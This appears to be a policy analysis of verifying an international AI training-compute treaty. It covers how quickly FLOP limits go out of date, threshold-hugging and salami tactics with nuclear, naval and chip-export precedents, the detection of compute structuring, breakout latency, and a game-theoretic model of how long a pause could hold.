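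Some definitions are written to prevent evasion. A chip can do more operations per second with less precise arithmetic, so the draft counts either the operations performed or their standard-precision equivalent, whichever is higher. The cluster rule in *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It covers only computing speed, while the fuller draft also counts memory, to make it harder to spread a secret run across many small groups of chips.

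### How quickly the limits go out of date

A missile with three warheads is about as dangerous ten years later, but the model that 10^24 operations can produce gets more capable every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a capability that took 10^24 FLOP when the treaty was signed.

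| Years after signing | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster that would still need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 730 days | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 243 days | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 H100s |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 H100s |

After three years, a single H100 would be more than enough. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research into better training methods and letting monitored runs use only approved techniques. The table therefore shows what happens if those bans fail completely. The decline could be faster, since MIRI says recent data suggest a steeper trend. It could also come in a single step, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is estimated to have cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as nearly two years of ordinary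 progress would.

The limits are also becoming less strict as training methods improve, even though no one has adopted them yet. A year has passed since the draft appeared. If the threefold annual trend has held, a run at the 10^24 limit would now match a 3 × 10^24 run using the methods of late 2025. DeepSeek-V3, one of the near-frontier models the limit was meant to exclude, used about that much compute.

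Adding up all training operations can also mislead. OpenAI made its o1 model by giving an existing model relatively little extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* found that o1 did much better than the earlier GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests, and judged that spending the same computing on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. A separate, lower limit for further training is therefore sensible, although 10^23 operations is still a guess.

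The draft's FLOP limits apply only to computation that changes a model's parameters, so they don't cover the gains from run-time reasoning that Daley described. The draft also lets people keep using models trained before the agreement, however large. Scher and colleagues accept that if one of those models were already dangerous, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. Each new frontier model trained before the agreement makes the training limit less useful.

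### Counting the capacity to train or the training itself

The cluster rule counts the capacity to train, much as SALT I counted silos. The FLOP limits apply to actual training, so they are closer to New START's inspections of real warheads.

Capacity is easier to check because chips are still there when inspectors arrive, whereas a finished run leaves few traces. But the cluster rule also covers harmless owners, since a well-funded university laboratory might have about 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Like any chip inventory, the rule can't show what state B's 200 registered data centers are doing. To limit B by capacity alone, a treaty would have to cap the number of chips it owned, which would leave less computing power for B's commercial customers.

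A limit on training doesn't affect those customers, but it requires the monitor to know what the chips did. The draft combines the two and adds a default rule that the owner must switch off any group of chips about which monitors can't get enough assurance. B would then lose by keeping its data centers hard to monitor, but a compliant operator would also lose if verification tools weren't good enough to confirm its compliance.

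As access improved, nuclear treaties moved from counting the warheads a missile could carry toward counting those it actually carried. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes early agreements that relied largely on satellites and later ones that added declarations and inspections. An AI agreement could likewise begin by registering chips and add a training limit once network taps and reruns work reliably. Until then, though, registration would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

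### Revising the limits

The draft lets its technical body propose new limits, which the United States or China could veto. The body's director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without both governments' approval. The body could test models trained in the monitored range to judge when a change is needed. The parties would also hold a review conference every three years, by which time the threefold annual trend would have made unchanged limits 27 times too loose.

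If either government vetoes a change, the old limit stays in force and permits more capable models each year as algorithms improve, so a government that wants a looser limit only has to block changes. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would instead let an international agency lower the limit to offset better algorithms. Negotiators could also write the decline into the treaty, so that the limit fell threefold every year unless both governments agreed to stop it. A veto would then protect the stricter limit. START I had a similar advantage with new missiles because flight tests largely determined how many warheads each type counted as carrying, so the parties rarely needed to bargain over the number.

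Lowering the limit keeps it tied to capability but makes compliance harder to observe. After three threefold cuts, one of B's data centers could reach the limit in under three hours. If the trend continued, the monitor would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

For this reason, some people see compute limits as temporary. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls training compute a useful proxy until capability tests mature. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts disagree about what role compute thresholds should play. Negotiators could use capability tests to decide when to move a limit, but the tests would require a finished model, and a violator wouldn't hand one over.

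## Staying just under a limit and crossing it in small steps

When a limit is published, state B also knows exactly how far it can go. Threshold-hugging means keeping an activity just inside a limit, which complies with the wording of an agreement even if it defeats the purpose. Salami tactics break the agreement, but in steps so small that no single one seems worth punishing. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, a run of 9.9 × 10^23 is threshold-hugging. A run of 1.1 × 10^24, followed a few months later by one of 1.3 × 10^24, looks like salami tactics. If state A's measurements are off by 20 percent, it may not be able to tell the legal run from the first illegal one.

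### Why small steps often go unpunished

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling illustrates salami tactics with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades. A parent who lets each step pass ends up shouting at the child not to swim out of sight. Governments have the same trouble, because no commitment covers every detail and nobody starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across a border. A state can therefore trespass a little, call it an accident if anyone objects, and treat it as a precedent for going further if nobody does.

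Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, reduces the victim's choice to an inequality. The victim lets a step pass when

r > v(i + x).

Here r is what the victim loses by retaliating, v is the chance that retaliation reverses the step, i is what the victim loses from the step, and x is the further loss it expects if it does nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that A loses 2 from an oversized training run by B and would lose 5 by retaliating, which works half the time. If A thinks the run is a one-off, retaliating would save it 1 on average, so it does nothing. If A expects ten more runs, retaliating would save it 11 on average, so it retaliates. B therefore wants each step to look like an isolated mistake.

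The worrying term for AI is v. Once B has trained a model and copied it, sanctions can't undo that, so v is close to zero and, under the formula, A does nothing however large the loss. The formula overstates the case for inaction, though, because it omits the benefit to A of discouraging the next training run, even if the punishment leaves the existing model in place.

### Conceding with open eyes

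Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that a state may concede repeatedly even if it sees exactly what is happening. In his model, one state takes a small part of a disputed territory in each period, and the other accepts the loss or goes to war. Territory adds to military strength, so each loss leaves the second state less able to resist the next.

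In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. The aggressor can then take a slice of c(1 − δ)^2 in each period, where c is the victim's cost of war and δ is the weight it gives the next period relative to this one. If the whole territory is worth 1 per period, c is 2 and δ is 0.9, then holding all of it forever is worth 10, and each slice is 2 percent of the territory.

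A victim with half the territory can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from fighting now. If it accepts the loss, it keeps 0.48 this period and can still fight in the next, an option worth 0.9 × (4.8 − 2) = 2.52 today. The total is also 3, so it gains nothing by fighting now. The same reasoning applies in every later period, and after 25 periods the victim has nothing left. If territory had no effect on military strength, the aggressor could take 20 percent at once but would then have to stop.

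The outcome depends on how much strength each slice adds. If extra territory makes little difference to the odds near an even split, the concessions lead to a stable balance. If a slice would suddenly add a lot of strength, as control of a river crossing might, the victim may prefer war, since the aggressor can't credibly promise not to exploit its new advantage. Fearon doesn't discuss AI, but his model suggests that A would tolerate gradual overshoots more readily than a run it expected to automate B's research. A would have to recognize such a run in advance, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

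### Small seizures of territory

The best historical evidence comes from territorial disputes. In a fait accompli, one side changes the situation without the other's consent, and the other must either accept the change or try to reverse it. Maass cites research by the political scientist Dan Altman, who found that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by threats. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) also found that two thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries.

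Dan Altman's new book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have persisted, but miscalculated seizures have also started many of the wars of that period, so small steps are still risky. The figure for gray areas also needs some caution, because states are most likely to have a genuine claim where borders are unclear.

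### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

The 1922 naval treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit the number of cruisers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. StMU Research Scholars, a student history site, says navies treated the maximum as the normal size.

Italy's designers couldn't fit the armor, guns and speed the navy wanted within the 10,000-ton limit, and naval commanders agreed to exceed it. The four ships of the Zara class displaced between 11,326 and 11,712 tons, 13 to 17 percent over the limit, and had three times the armor of the previous class. Naval Gazing (2018), an enthusiast's site, describes Japan's Mogami class as probably the worst offender.

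Foreign navies could easily recognize a cruiser but couldn't weigh it. The treaty counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Naval Gazing points out that no ship was ever in that condition. A Zara-class ship weighed about 14,000 tons fully loaded, so an observer had to know how much fuel and water to subtract. In 1936 a fuel explosion happened to force one of these ships, the *Gorizia*, into Gibraltar, where British shipyard inspectors discovered that she was far too heavy. By then she had been in service for more than four years, and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

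### Chips built to the export limit

Nvidia legally stayed just under a limit set by American export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a set processing speed and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second, as Nvidia's A100 did. The following month Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which processed just as fast but connected to other chips at 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

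In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and scored chips on processing performance. The main restriction began at 4,800 points. A lower tier, which began at 2,400 for some chips, required exporters to notify the government before a sale. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It had about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed, but its memory was faster, which helps with inference and did not count toward the score.

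Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the export limit, she would restrict it the next day. The government didn't require a license for Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, and a few months later it agreed to grant licenses. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200.

A training cap would probably have the same effect on developers, who would plan their runs to finish just below it. A cluster of runs at 95 percent of the limit would be poor evidence of cheating, because compliant developers would produce it too.

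### The 150-kiloton dispute

Measurement error made it hard to tell whether the Soviet Union was keeping its nuclear tests just under a limit or crossing it in small steps. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons from March 1976. The Soviet Union carried out many tests near that limit. The United States estimated their size from seismic waves, with an error of about a factor of two, so a legal test could look like one of 300 kilotons.

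Part of the error pushed every estimate upward. American scientists had learned how wave size relates to explosive yield from tests in Nevada, but the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens the waves less. Without a correction, a Soviet test could look two or three times too large, and experts disagreed about how much to correct. In January 1984 the Reagan administration called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation" but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous. Many seismologists rejected the charge. The CIA adopted a method in 1986 that lowered its estimates, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the overall pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

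Because designers can't predict a yield exactly, the two governments had agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. This allowance didn't help while they disagreed about which tests had exceeded the limit. Better measurement of yields helped more. In 1988 each side used instruments close to the blast to measure an explosion at the other's test site, and a 1990 protocol gave both the right to do this for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons.

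### A training limit with a factor-of-two error

Suppose A's estimates of B's training compute are within a factor of two of the truth 95 percent of the time, and are as likely to be too high as too low. The table assumes the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It compares a strict rule, under which A raises an alarm when its estimate exceeds the 10^24 limit, with a cautious rule, under which A waits until its estimate reaches twice the limit.

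| True size of the run (FLOP) | Chance of an alarm, strict rule | Chance of an alarm, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | 2.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 10^24 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 70% | 7% |
| 1.5 × 10^24 | 87% | 21% |
| 2 × 10^24 | 97.5% | 50% |
| 4 × 10^24 | Over 99.9% | 97.5% |

Under the strict rule, a state that stops exactly at the limit faces an accusation half the time. A can confidently call a run a violation only if its estimate is above 2 × 10^24, and can confidently clear a run only if the estimate is below 5 × 10^23. A violator has to reach 4 × 10^24 before the cautious rule is almost certain to catch it.

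Repetition helps A if the errors are independent. The average of ten estimates would be accurate to within about 25 percent, enough to distinguish a series of runs at 1.5 × 10^24 from a series at the limit. But if A is wrong about the speed of B's chips, all ten estimates will share that error, and averaging won't remove it. The American estimates of Soviet tests also had a shared error.

### Iran's steps after 2019

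Iran exceeded its limits openly, so the dispute was over whether it had a right to. The 2015 nuclear deal capped the quantity of Iran's enriched uranium and its purity, meaning the share of uranium-235. Weapons usually use uranium of around 90 percent purity. The United States left the deal and restored sanctions in 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the caps.

| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the deal |
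|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stock of enriched uranium passes 300 kg | 300 kg |
| July 2019 | Enriches to about 4.5% | 3.67% |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | None there for 15 years |
| January 2020 | Stops observing limits on centrifuge numbers | 5,060 enriching uranium |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20% | 3.67% |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% | 3.67% |

Each increase in purity shortened the time Iran would need to make material for a bomb. Iran argued that the deal let it reduce its commitments once the United States broke its own, and that it could reverse every step. Britain, France and Germany disagreed and started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. By the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The three European countries didn't bring back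 United Nations sanctions until that September.

The delay was partly due to the deal's main penalty. It would have restored all the UN sanctions at once and probably ended the deal, so it was a poor response to a rise in enrichment from 3.67 to 4.5 percent.

Iran's conduct fits salami tactics only in part. Its leaders presented the early steps as a way to press Europe for relief from American sanctions. The jumps to 20 and 60 percent enrichment came after the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist and the sabotage of the Natanz plant. Maass notes that salami tactics don't require a plan, since a state can also take opportunities as they arise.

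### Compute structuring

Financial criminals sometimes break a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, a practice called structuring. In compute structuring, an AI developer splits or alters computing jobs to stay outside a rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that cloud companies watch for this, and argued that a violator would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough computing power to share a frontier training run.

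Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, build on that proposal. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
- These companies can record each job's size, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
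- Developers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

Detection then has two stages. A cloud company first flags any job that might be training, judging by its total operations, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines. The threshold for flagging operations is far below the legal limit, at 10^24 for a reporting rule that starts at 10^26. The monitor then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, including those that follow one another and those that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. It carries out an inspection if the total operations cross the legal limit, or if the combined speed could train a frontier model within three or four years.

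Seferis and Fist defend this by argument, without testing it experimentally. They argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training needs, and that splitting a run over time doesn't change its total. They acknowledge one case in which their method would fail: parallel training with almost no communication between sites. They doubt such training would work at the frontier, because the experiments they cite used four servers with eight chips each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion, that newer training methods make structuring across providers much more feasible and that work on identifying customers and monitoring their jobs is progressing too slowly.

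The method also depends on recognizing training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that the defense "collapses" if customers can disguise their jobs from the cloud company. Results in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) are encouraging. A classifier using physical signals detected 94 to 100 percent of undisguised training. It detected 90 to 100 percent of one kind of disguised training, and 98 to 100 percent after it had learned from disguised examples. The researchers had set its threshold so that it mistook no genuine inference or non-AI work for training.

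The assumptions would be less likely to hold under a treaty between rivals than under domestic regulation. Seferis and Fist assume a dishonest customer and an honest cloud company, but B's government might control the cloud companies too, and A would then need its own source for the totals. They also regard a run that takes three years as effectively harmless, because the frontier will have moved on. If an agreement stops the frontier from advancing, a slow secret run would still be valuable. And under a cap of 10^24, the same hundredfold margin would put the screening line at 10^22, which ten of B's chips would pass in 29 days, as would many ordinary customers.

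### Margins, totals and penalties

Negotiators can leave a safety margin by setting the limit well below the level they fear. If real danger started at 4 × 10^24 operations, a limit of 10^24 with the cautious alarm rule would catch 97.5 percent of dangerous runs while rarely accusing a compliant state, but it would also ban many harmless runs between the two levels. A margin doesn't stop anyone from staying just under the limit, as the H20 showed, but it can make doing so harmless. If better algorithms keep cutting the operations needed by a factor of three each year, a fourfold margin lasts about 15 months.

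Counting related runs together against the limit deals with splitting, provided the agreement defines "related". Two runs clearly belong together if one starts from the parameters the other produced. Adding up all of a customer's runs would be simpler but would flag a university with a hundred separate projects.

Graduated penalties are more believable than a threat to abandon the agreement over a small breach, so Maass recommends a range of less drastic responses. But a penalty that shrinks in proportion to the breach stops deterring breaches just over the limit, where detection is weakest. In the inspection example, a penalty of four times the gain from cheating required a 20 percent chance of detection. The cautious rule barely reaches that chance for a run of 1.5 × 10^24. For a run of 1.2 × 10^24, the chance is only 7 percent, so the penalty would have to be about 12 times the gain. An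 agreement therefore needs a minimum penalty for any confirmed breach, and it could increase the penalty for each repeat breach.

If A and B agreed on responses in advance, A would not have to decide whether each small step was worth a quarrel. B might have to hand over its records if an estimate exceeded 5 × 10^23, accept an inspection if it exceeded the limit, and stop the run if it exceeded twice the limit. Both sides should see the same readings. *Unobserved Offers Bargaining*, which models salami tactics under imperfect monitoring, finds that deterrence may be impossible if only the responding side sees the evidence.

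A fixed schedule also lets B know in advance what response each step will bring. For commitments too ambiguous to honor in every detail, Schelling suggested a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable" as a second-best remedy, because it makes loopholes less tempting. But when estimates can be off by a factor of two, an unreasonable response could easily punish a legal run and wreck the agreement. Random inspections would keep B uncertain with less risk.

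Any of these responses has to come before the run ends. An agreement could require every large run to pause at half the limit until monitors confirm the total. One of B's 10,000-chip data centers would go from half the limit to the full 10^24 in about a day and a half, so the pause would have to be automatic.

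## How quickly permitted AI capacity could become prohibited capability

Pausing a training run at half the limit helps only if state A has time to act before state B finishes. That time depends on what B already has. A compliant B keeps 2 million chips, the people who operate them and every model it has trained, all of which would help if it decided to cheat. Nuclear specialists have studied the same problem for decades, because a country with a civilian nuclear industry also has much of what it needs for a bomb.

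### Latency, hedging and breakout

Latency is having the means to build a prohibited capability quickly. Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, asks how fast a government could build a nuclear weapon if it chose to. Researchers usually count a country as latent if it can enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, since making the material for a weapon is the hardest step. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, identified about 250 enrichment and plutonium extraction sites in 33 countries since the 1940s.

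Hedging is deliberately keeping those means as an option. The distinction is about intent, as Brewer stresses in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), so two countries with identical equipment can differ in whether they are hedging. In *Never Say Never Again* (2003), Levite used hedging to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that people predicted in the 1960s never appeared.

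*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) lists hedging as one of four ways to pursue the bomb, and Narang's later book divides hedgers into three kinds. According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Argentina and Brazil had the technical pieces, while Japan and Germany hedge in case the United States abandons them. "Hard hedgers" such as Sweden and Switzerland had no such close ally. The Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb* describes their position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never".

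A deliberate option to build nuclear weapons is difficult to tell from a by-product of civilian industry. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 countries that have been latent at some time. Ten of them have or once had nuclear weapons, 17 more had a weapons program at some point, and only five had purely civilian programs. Rivalries, alliances and economic capacity predicted which countries became latent, but energy needs generally didn't. Even the five civilian cases are debatable. Spain is one, but Fuhrmann cites a 1987 *El País* report that Spanish officials saw their nuclear facilities as a deterrent against countries in North Africa.

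Breakout is a rush from permitted activity to the prohibited capability, and the response window is the time others have to react. A state can break out openly, either by using its declared facilities or by leaving the treaty first. The Washington Institute says North Korea is the only member of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty to have done so.

### The one-year target in the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* points out that the deal doesn't mention this target. The target follows from the deal's limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium, which would have kept this breakout time above a year at Iran's declared facilities for at least ten years. The limits began to expire in January 2026.

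Breakout time is roughly the remaining enrichment work divided by the speed at which the centrifuges can do it. Starting with purer uranium shortens it sharply, because most of the work comes at the beginning. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, the limit under the Iran nuclear deal, takes more than two thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent, and enriching it to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of that work. By May 2025, after Iran had built up a stock at 60 percent, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iran's breakout time at "probably less than one week".

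That week covers only the material. The Congressional Research Service (2022) treats building a device that Iran could test as separate, further work, which would have given other countries more time to respond.

Going back to the old limits would not have restored the full year, because a state that dismantles its machines still knows how to build and run better ones. Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges, and US officials expected it to use that knowledge in any later breakout, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 update.

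### Does latency deter, provoke or give leverage?

Fuhrmann describes three ways in which a state without a bomb might deter an attack. It can threaten to build one, threaten to build one and later use it, or be so close to having one that an attacker can't be sure it doesn't already. He expects these threats to work only if the state can make bomb material, the stakes are high, and others believe it isn't racing for a weapon.

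To test this, Fuhrmann studied pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010 and measured how similarly they voted at the United Nations. When one country gained the ability to make bomb material but showed restraint, the pair's foreign policies became 8 to 12 percent more similar over at least six years. When it raced for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 percent less similar. He also found that restrained countries faced fewer international crises, while those racing for a bomb faced a significant risk of preventive attack. However, UN votes are an indirect measure of influence, and the result depends on Fuhrmann's own judgments about which programs were restrained.

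Latency may also help a state extract concessions. In an account published by the NPS Foundation, Volpe finds that a state has the most leverage at a middling level of capability. A state with little nuclear technology can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one that is close to having a bomb can't credibly promise to stop, so its rival gains little by conceding.

Iran tried to use its nuclear latency during the regional war that began in October 2023, and Brewer finds that it had some early success. The United States persuaded its European allies to hold off on censuring Iran in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would expand its program. In the spring of 2024, Iranian officials began openly threatening to build a bomb if Israel crossed certain lines. Israel struck air defenses linked to a nuclear site that April and missile factories in October. In June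 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

Fuhrmann's three conditions were arguably all present, since neither American nor Israeli intelligence thought Iran's leader had ordered a bomb. Brewer suggests that once Iran was so close to a bomb, the difference between keeping the option to build one and using that option stopped mattering much to Israel. American and Israeli intelligence also knew that Iran was secretly doing research that would shorten the remaining steps. Iran's air defenses and allies were severely weakened by then, so an attack looked less risky than a year earlier.

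Whitlark and Mehta also found that researchers may overstate latency's deterrent value. One war can't overturn an average over many countries, but Iran's experience suggests that latency is most dangerous when a state is both close to the threshold and easy to attack. State B would have a similar problem if State A came to believe that B could train a prohibited model within weeks.

### What a compliant state keeps

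The closest AI equivalents of enrichment capacity and partly enriched uranium are a stock of chips and a partly trained model. During training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, and can resume from any of them. A state that stopped training a permitted model just under a cap could therefore develop it into a prohibited one without starting over.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations and the cap is 10^26. The table shows how long B would need if it used the same 10,000-chip data centers as before. The last column assumes that each center's computing power has quadrupled, which takes a year if it doubles every six months.

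| Data centers redirected | Starting from nothing | Starting from a permitted model at the cap | The same, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,157 days | 868 days | 217 days |
| 10 | 116 days | 87 days | 22 days |
| 50 | 23 days | 17 days | 4 days |

Conversion would take longer in practice, because B would have to move customers off the chips, connect the sites and get a larger run to work reliably. Its staff would already know how to do much of this from permitted training. The data would be ready too, since text and practice problems collected for a permitted model also suit a bigger one. Vaynman and Volpe expect monitors to be more likely to detect a conversion the longer it takes, but here the slow parts would be mostly finished before the violation began.

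All of this is latency, and most of it comes with having an AI industry. If B were hedging, it might also keep a large cluster idle, pay a team of training experts who have no permitted project, or store a series of checkpoints just below the cap with the software to continue them. Each has a commercial explanation. The idle cluster, for example, could be spare capacity for a busy season. Together they would be better evidence that B was deliberately keeping open the option of building prohibited capability, though hedging would not break the agreement unless the negotiators had banned it.

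### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment capacity, but a pause on AI training doesn't stop a state from buying chips for permitted work. The state's breakout time can therefore shrink every month while it complies fully. Better algorithms also shorten breakout time, and a state can't unlearn them, just as Iran can't unlearn its experience with centrifuges.

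Uranium is also easier to account for than a model. If someone removes 10 kilograms from a store, the store is 10 kilograms short. Copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds it there can't tell whether copies exist. An attack would also be less useful against a model, because copies could survive. The June 2025 bombing of Iran failed to destroy its stock of 60 percent uranium, which lay in deep tunnels, and a file would be much easier to protect.

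The biggest difference is that AI has no equivalent of fissile material, which a bomb requires but most of the economy doesn't need. Chips come closest, but commercial customers need them too, and training doesn't use them up. AI also has no separate weapon-building stage apart from testing and deploying the model, so A would lose the extra time that a nuclear monitor can expect after the material is ready.

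### A pause with a shrinking window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause can last as computing power grows. Two countries, here called A and B, stop improving their AI but continue research on making it safe. A leads B by six months, and either might secretly resume improving its AI.

B makes progress in two ways, by its own research and by learning from what A has already done. If B's own research moves at a constant speed a, and it closes a share δ of the gap G each month by learning from A, then after A stops it catches up in

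ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Learning from A helps B less as the gap between them closes, so B needs longer than its six-month lag suggests. In Gan's full version, B needs 12 months, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from A. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from judgments by the AI Futures Project rather than measuring them.

The full version also assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year. Both countries' models stay frozen during the pause, but a secret program that starts later can use more chips. B would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, but 5.74 months if it started two years in, even though A's visible lead would not have changed.

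Gan then asks whether the two governments would keep the agreement. Each has four possible payoffs.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never answers (T) | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances (S) | 0.6 |

These payoffs are calculated from invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth 4, split equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and waiting subtracts 0.2. Each country's payoff when both pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

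Monitoring exposes a secret program at an average rate of m findings a month, arriving at random times. The response window w is the number of months in which a finding would still be useful. For a violation by B, it is B's catch-up time minus any delay before A can restart its own program. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If one comes, A restarts and both countries race, so B gets R. Otherwise B gets T. B prefers to comply if

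e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

So if the window halves, A needs twice as much monitoring. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months.

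| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement can no longer hold, whereas Plan A proposes a five-year pause. By month 24, both countries would do better by racing, which is worth 1.0 to each.

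Halving the cost of monitoring extends the date to month 31.8. The date goes no later because, from that point, B could not catch up before Gan's 36-month pause ends and A restarts on schedule, so the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the first day. If B committed to doing as much safety research as A, the date would extend to month 25.5, because the pause would be safer and so more valuable to both.

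### A 32 percent chance of detection

At the start of the pause, A needs only about a 32 percent chance of finding a secret program in time to deter B from cheating. At that level, a cheating B has a 32 percent chance of getting 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of getting 3.2, which average about 2.5, the same as it gets by complying. The inspection game described earlier gives the same answer, since B gains 0.7 if it cheats undetected and loses 1.5 if A catches it, and 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5) is about 32 percent.

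This much monitoring is enough to deter a government that has these payoffs and calculates correctly, but a government that attempted a breakout anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent, A would need 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. This would cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. Even if each country spent its entire gain on monitoring, A would catch only 49 percent of attempted breakouts in time. A government that regards one successful breakout as a disaster may therefore reject an agreement that works in Gan's sense.

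### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan says that the payoffs are illustrative and that the dates aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last. Small changes in the payoffs matter a great deal. If an unanswered breakout were worth more than about 3.9 instead of 3.2, with everything else the same, the agreement could not begin. Governments that expect AI to bring lasting military dominance might put the value much higher.

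The model also treats B as having won once it passes A's frozen models. In Gan's own simulation, B overtakes A during the pause, but A restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. So a breakout is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead has value in itself, for example because B can use it to attack. If only the final result matters, B has much less reason to cheat.

The date comes much sooner when the rivals are more alike. If B had as much computing power as A and were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost. For countries equal in both capability and computing power, Gan assumes a breakout is decisive only if it opens a lead of a certain size. If opening that lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, but if it takes six months, the agreement can't start.

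The model leaves out the security risks of transparency. The 27m covers only inspectors and equipment, but Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that states worry more about what inspectors will see than about those expenses. Suppose exposure imposes a further loss of 0.5 on each country, whether or not anyone cheats. Each would then spend at most 1.0 on monitoring, and the last date would fall from month 18.9 to around month 6.

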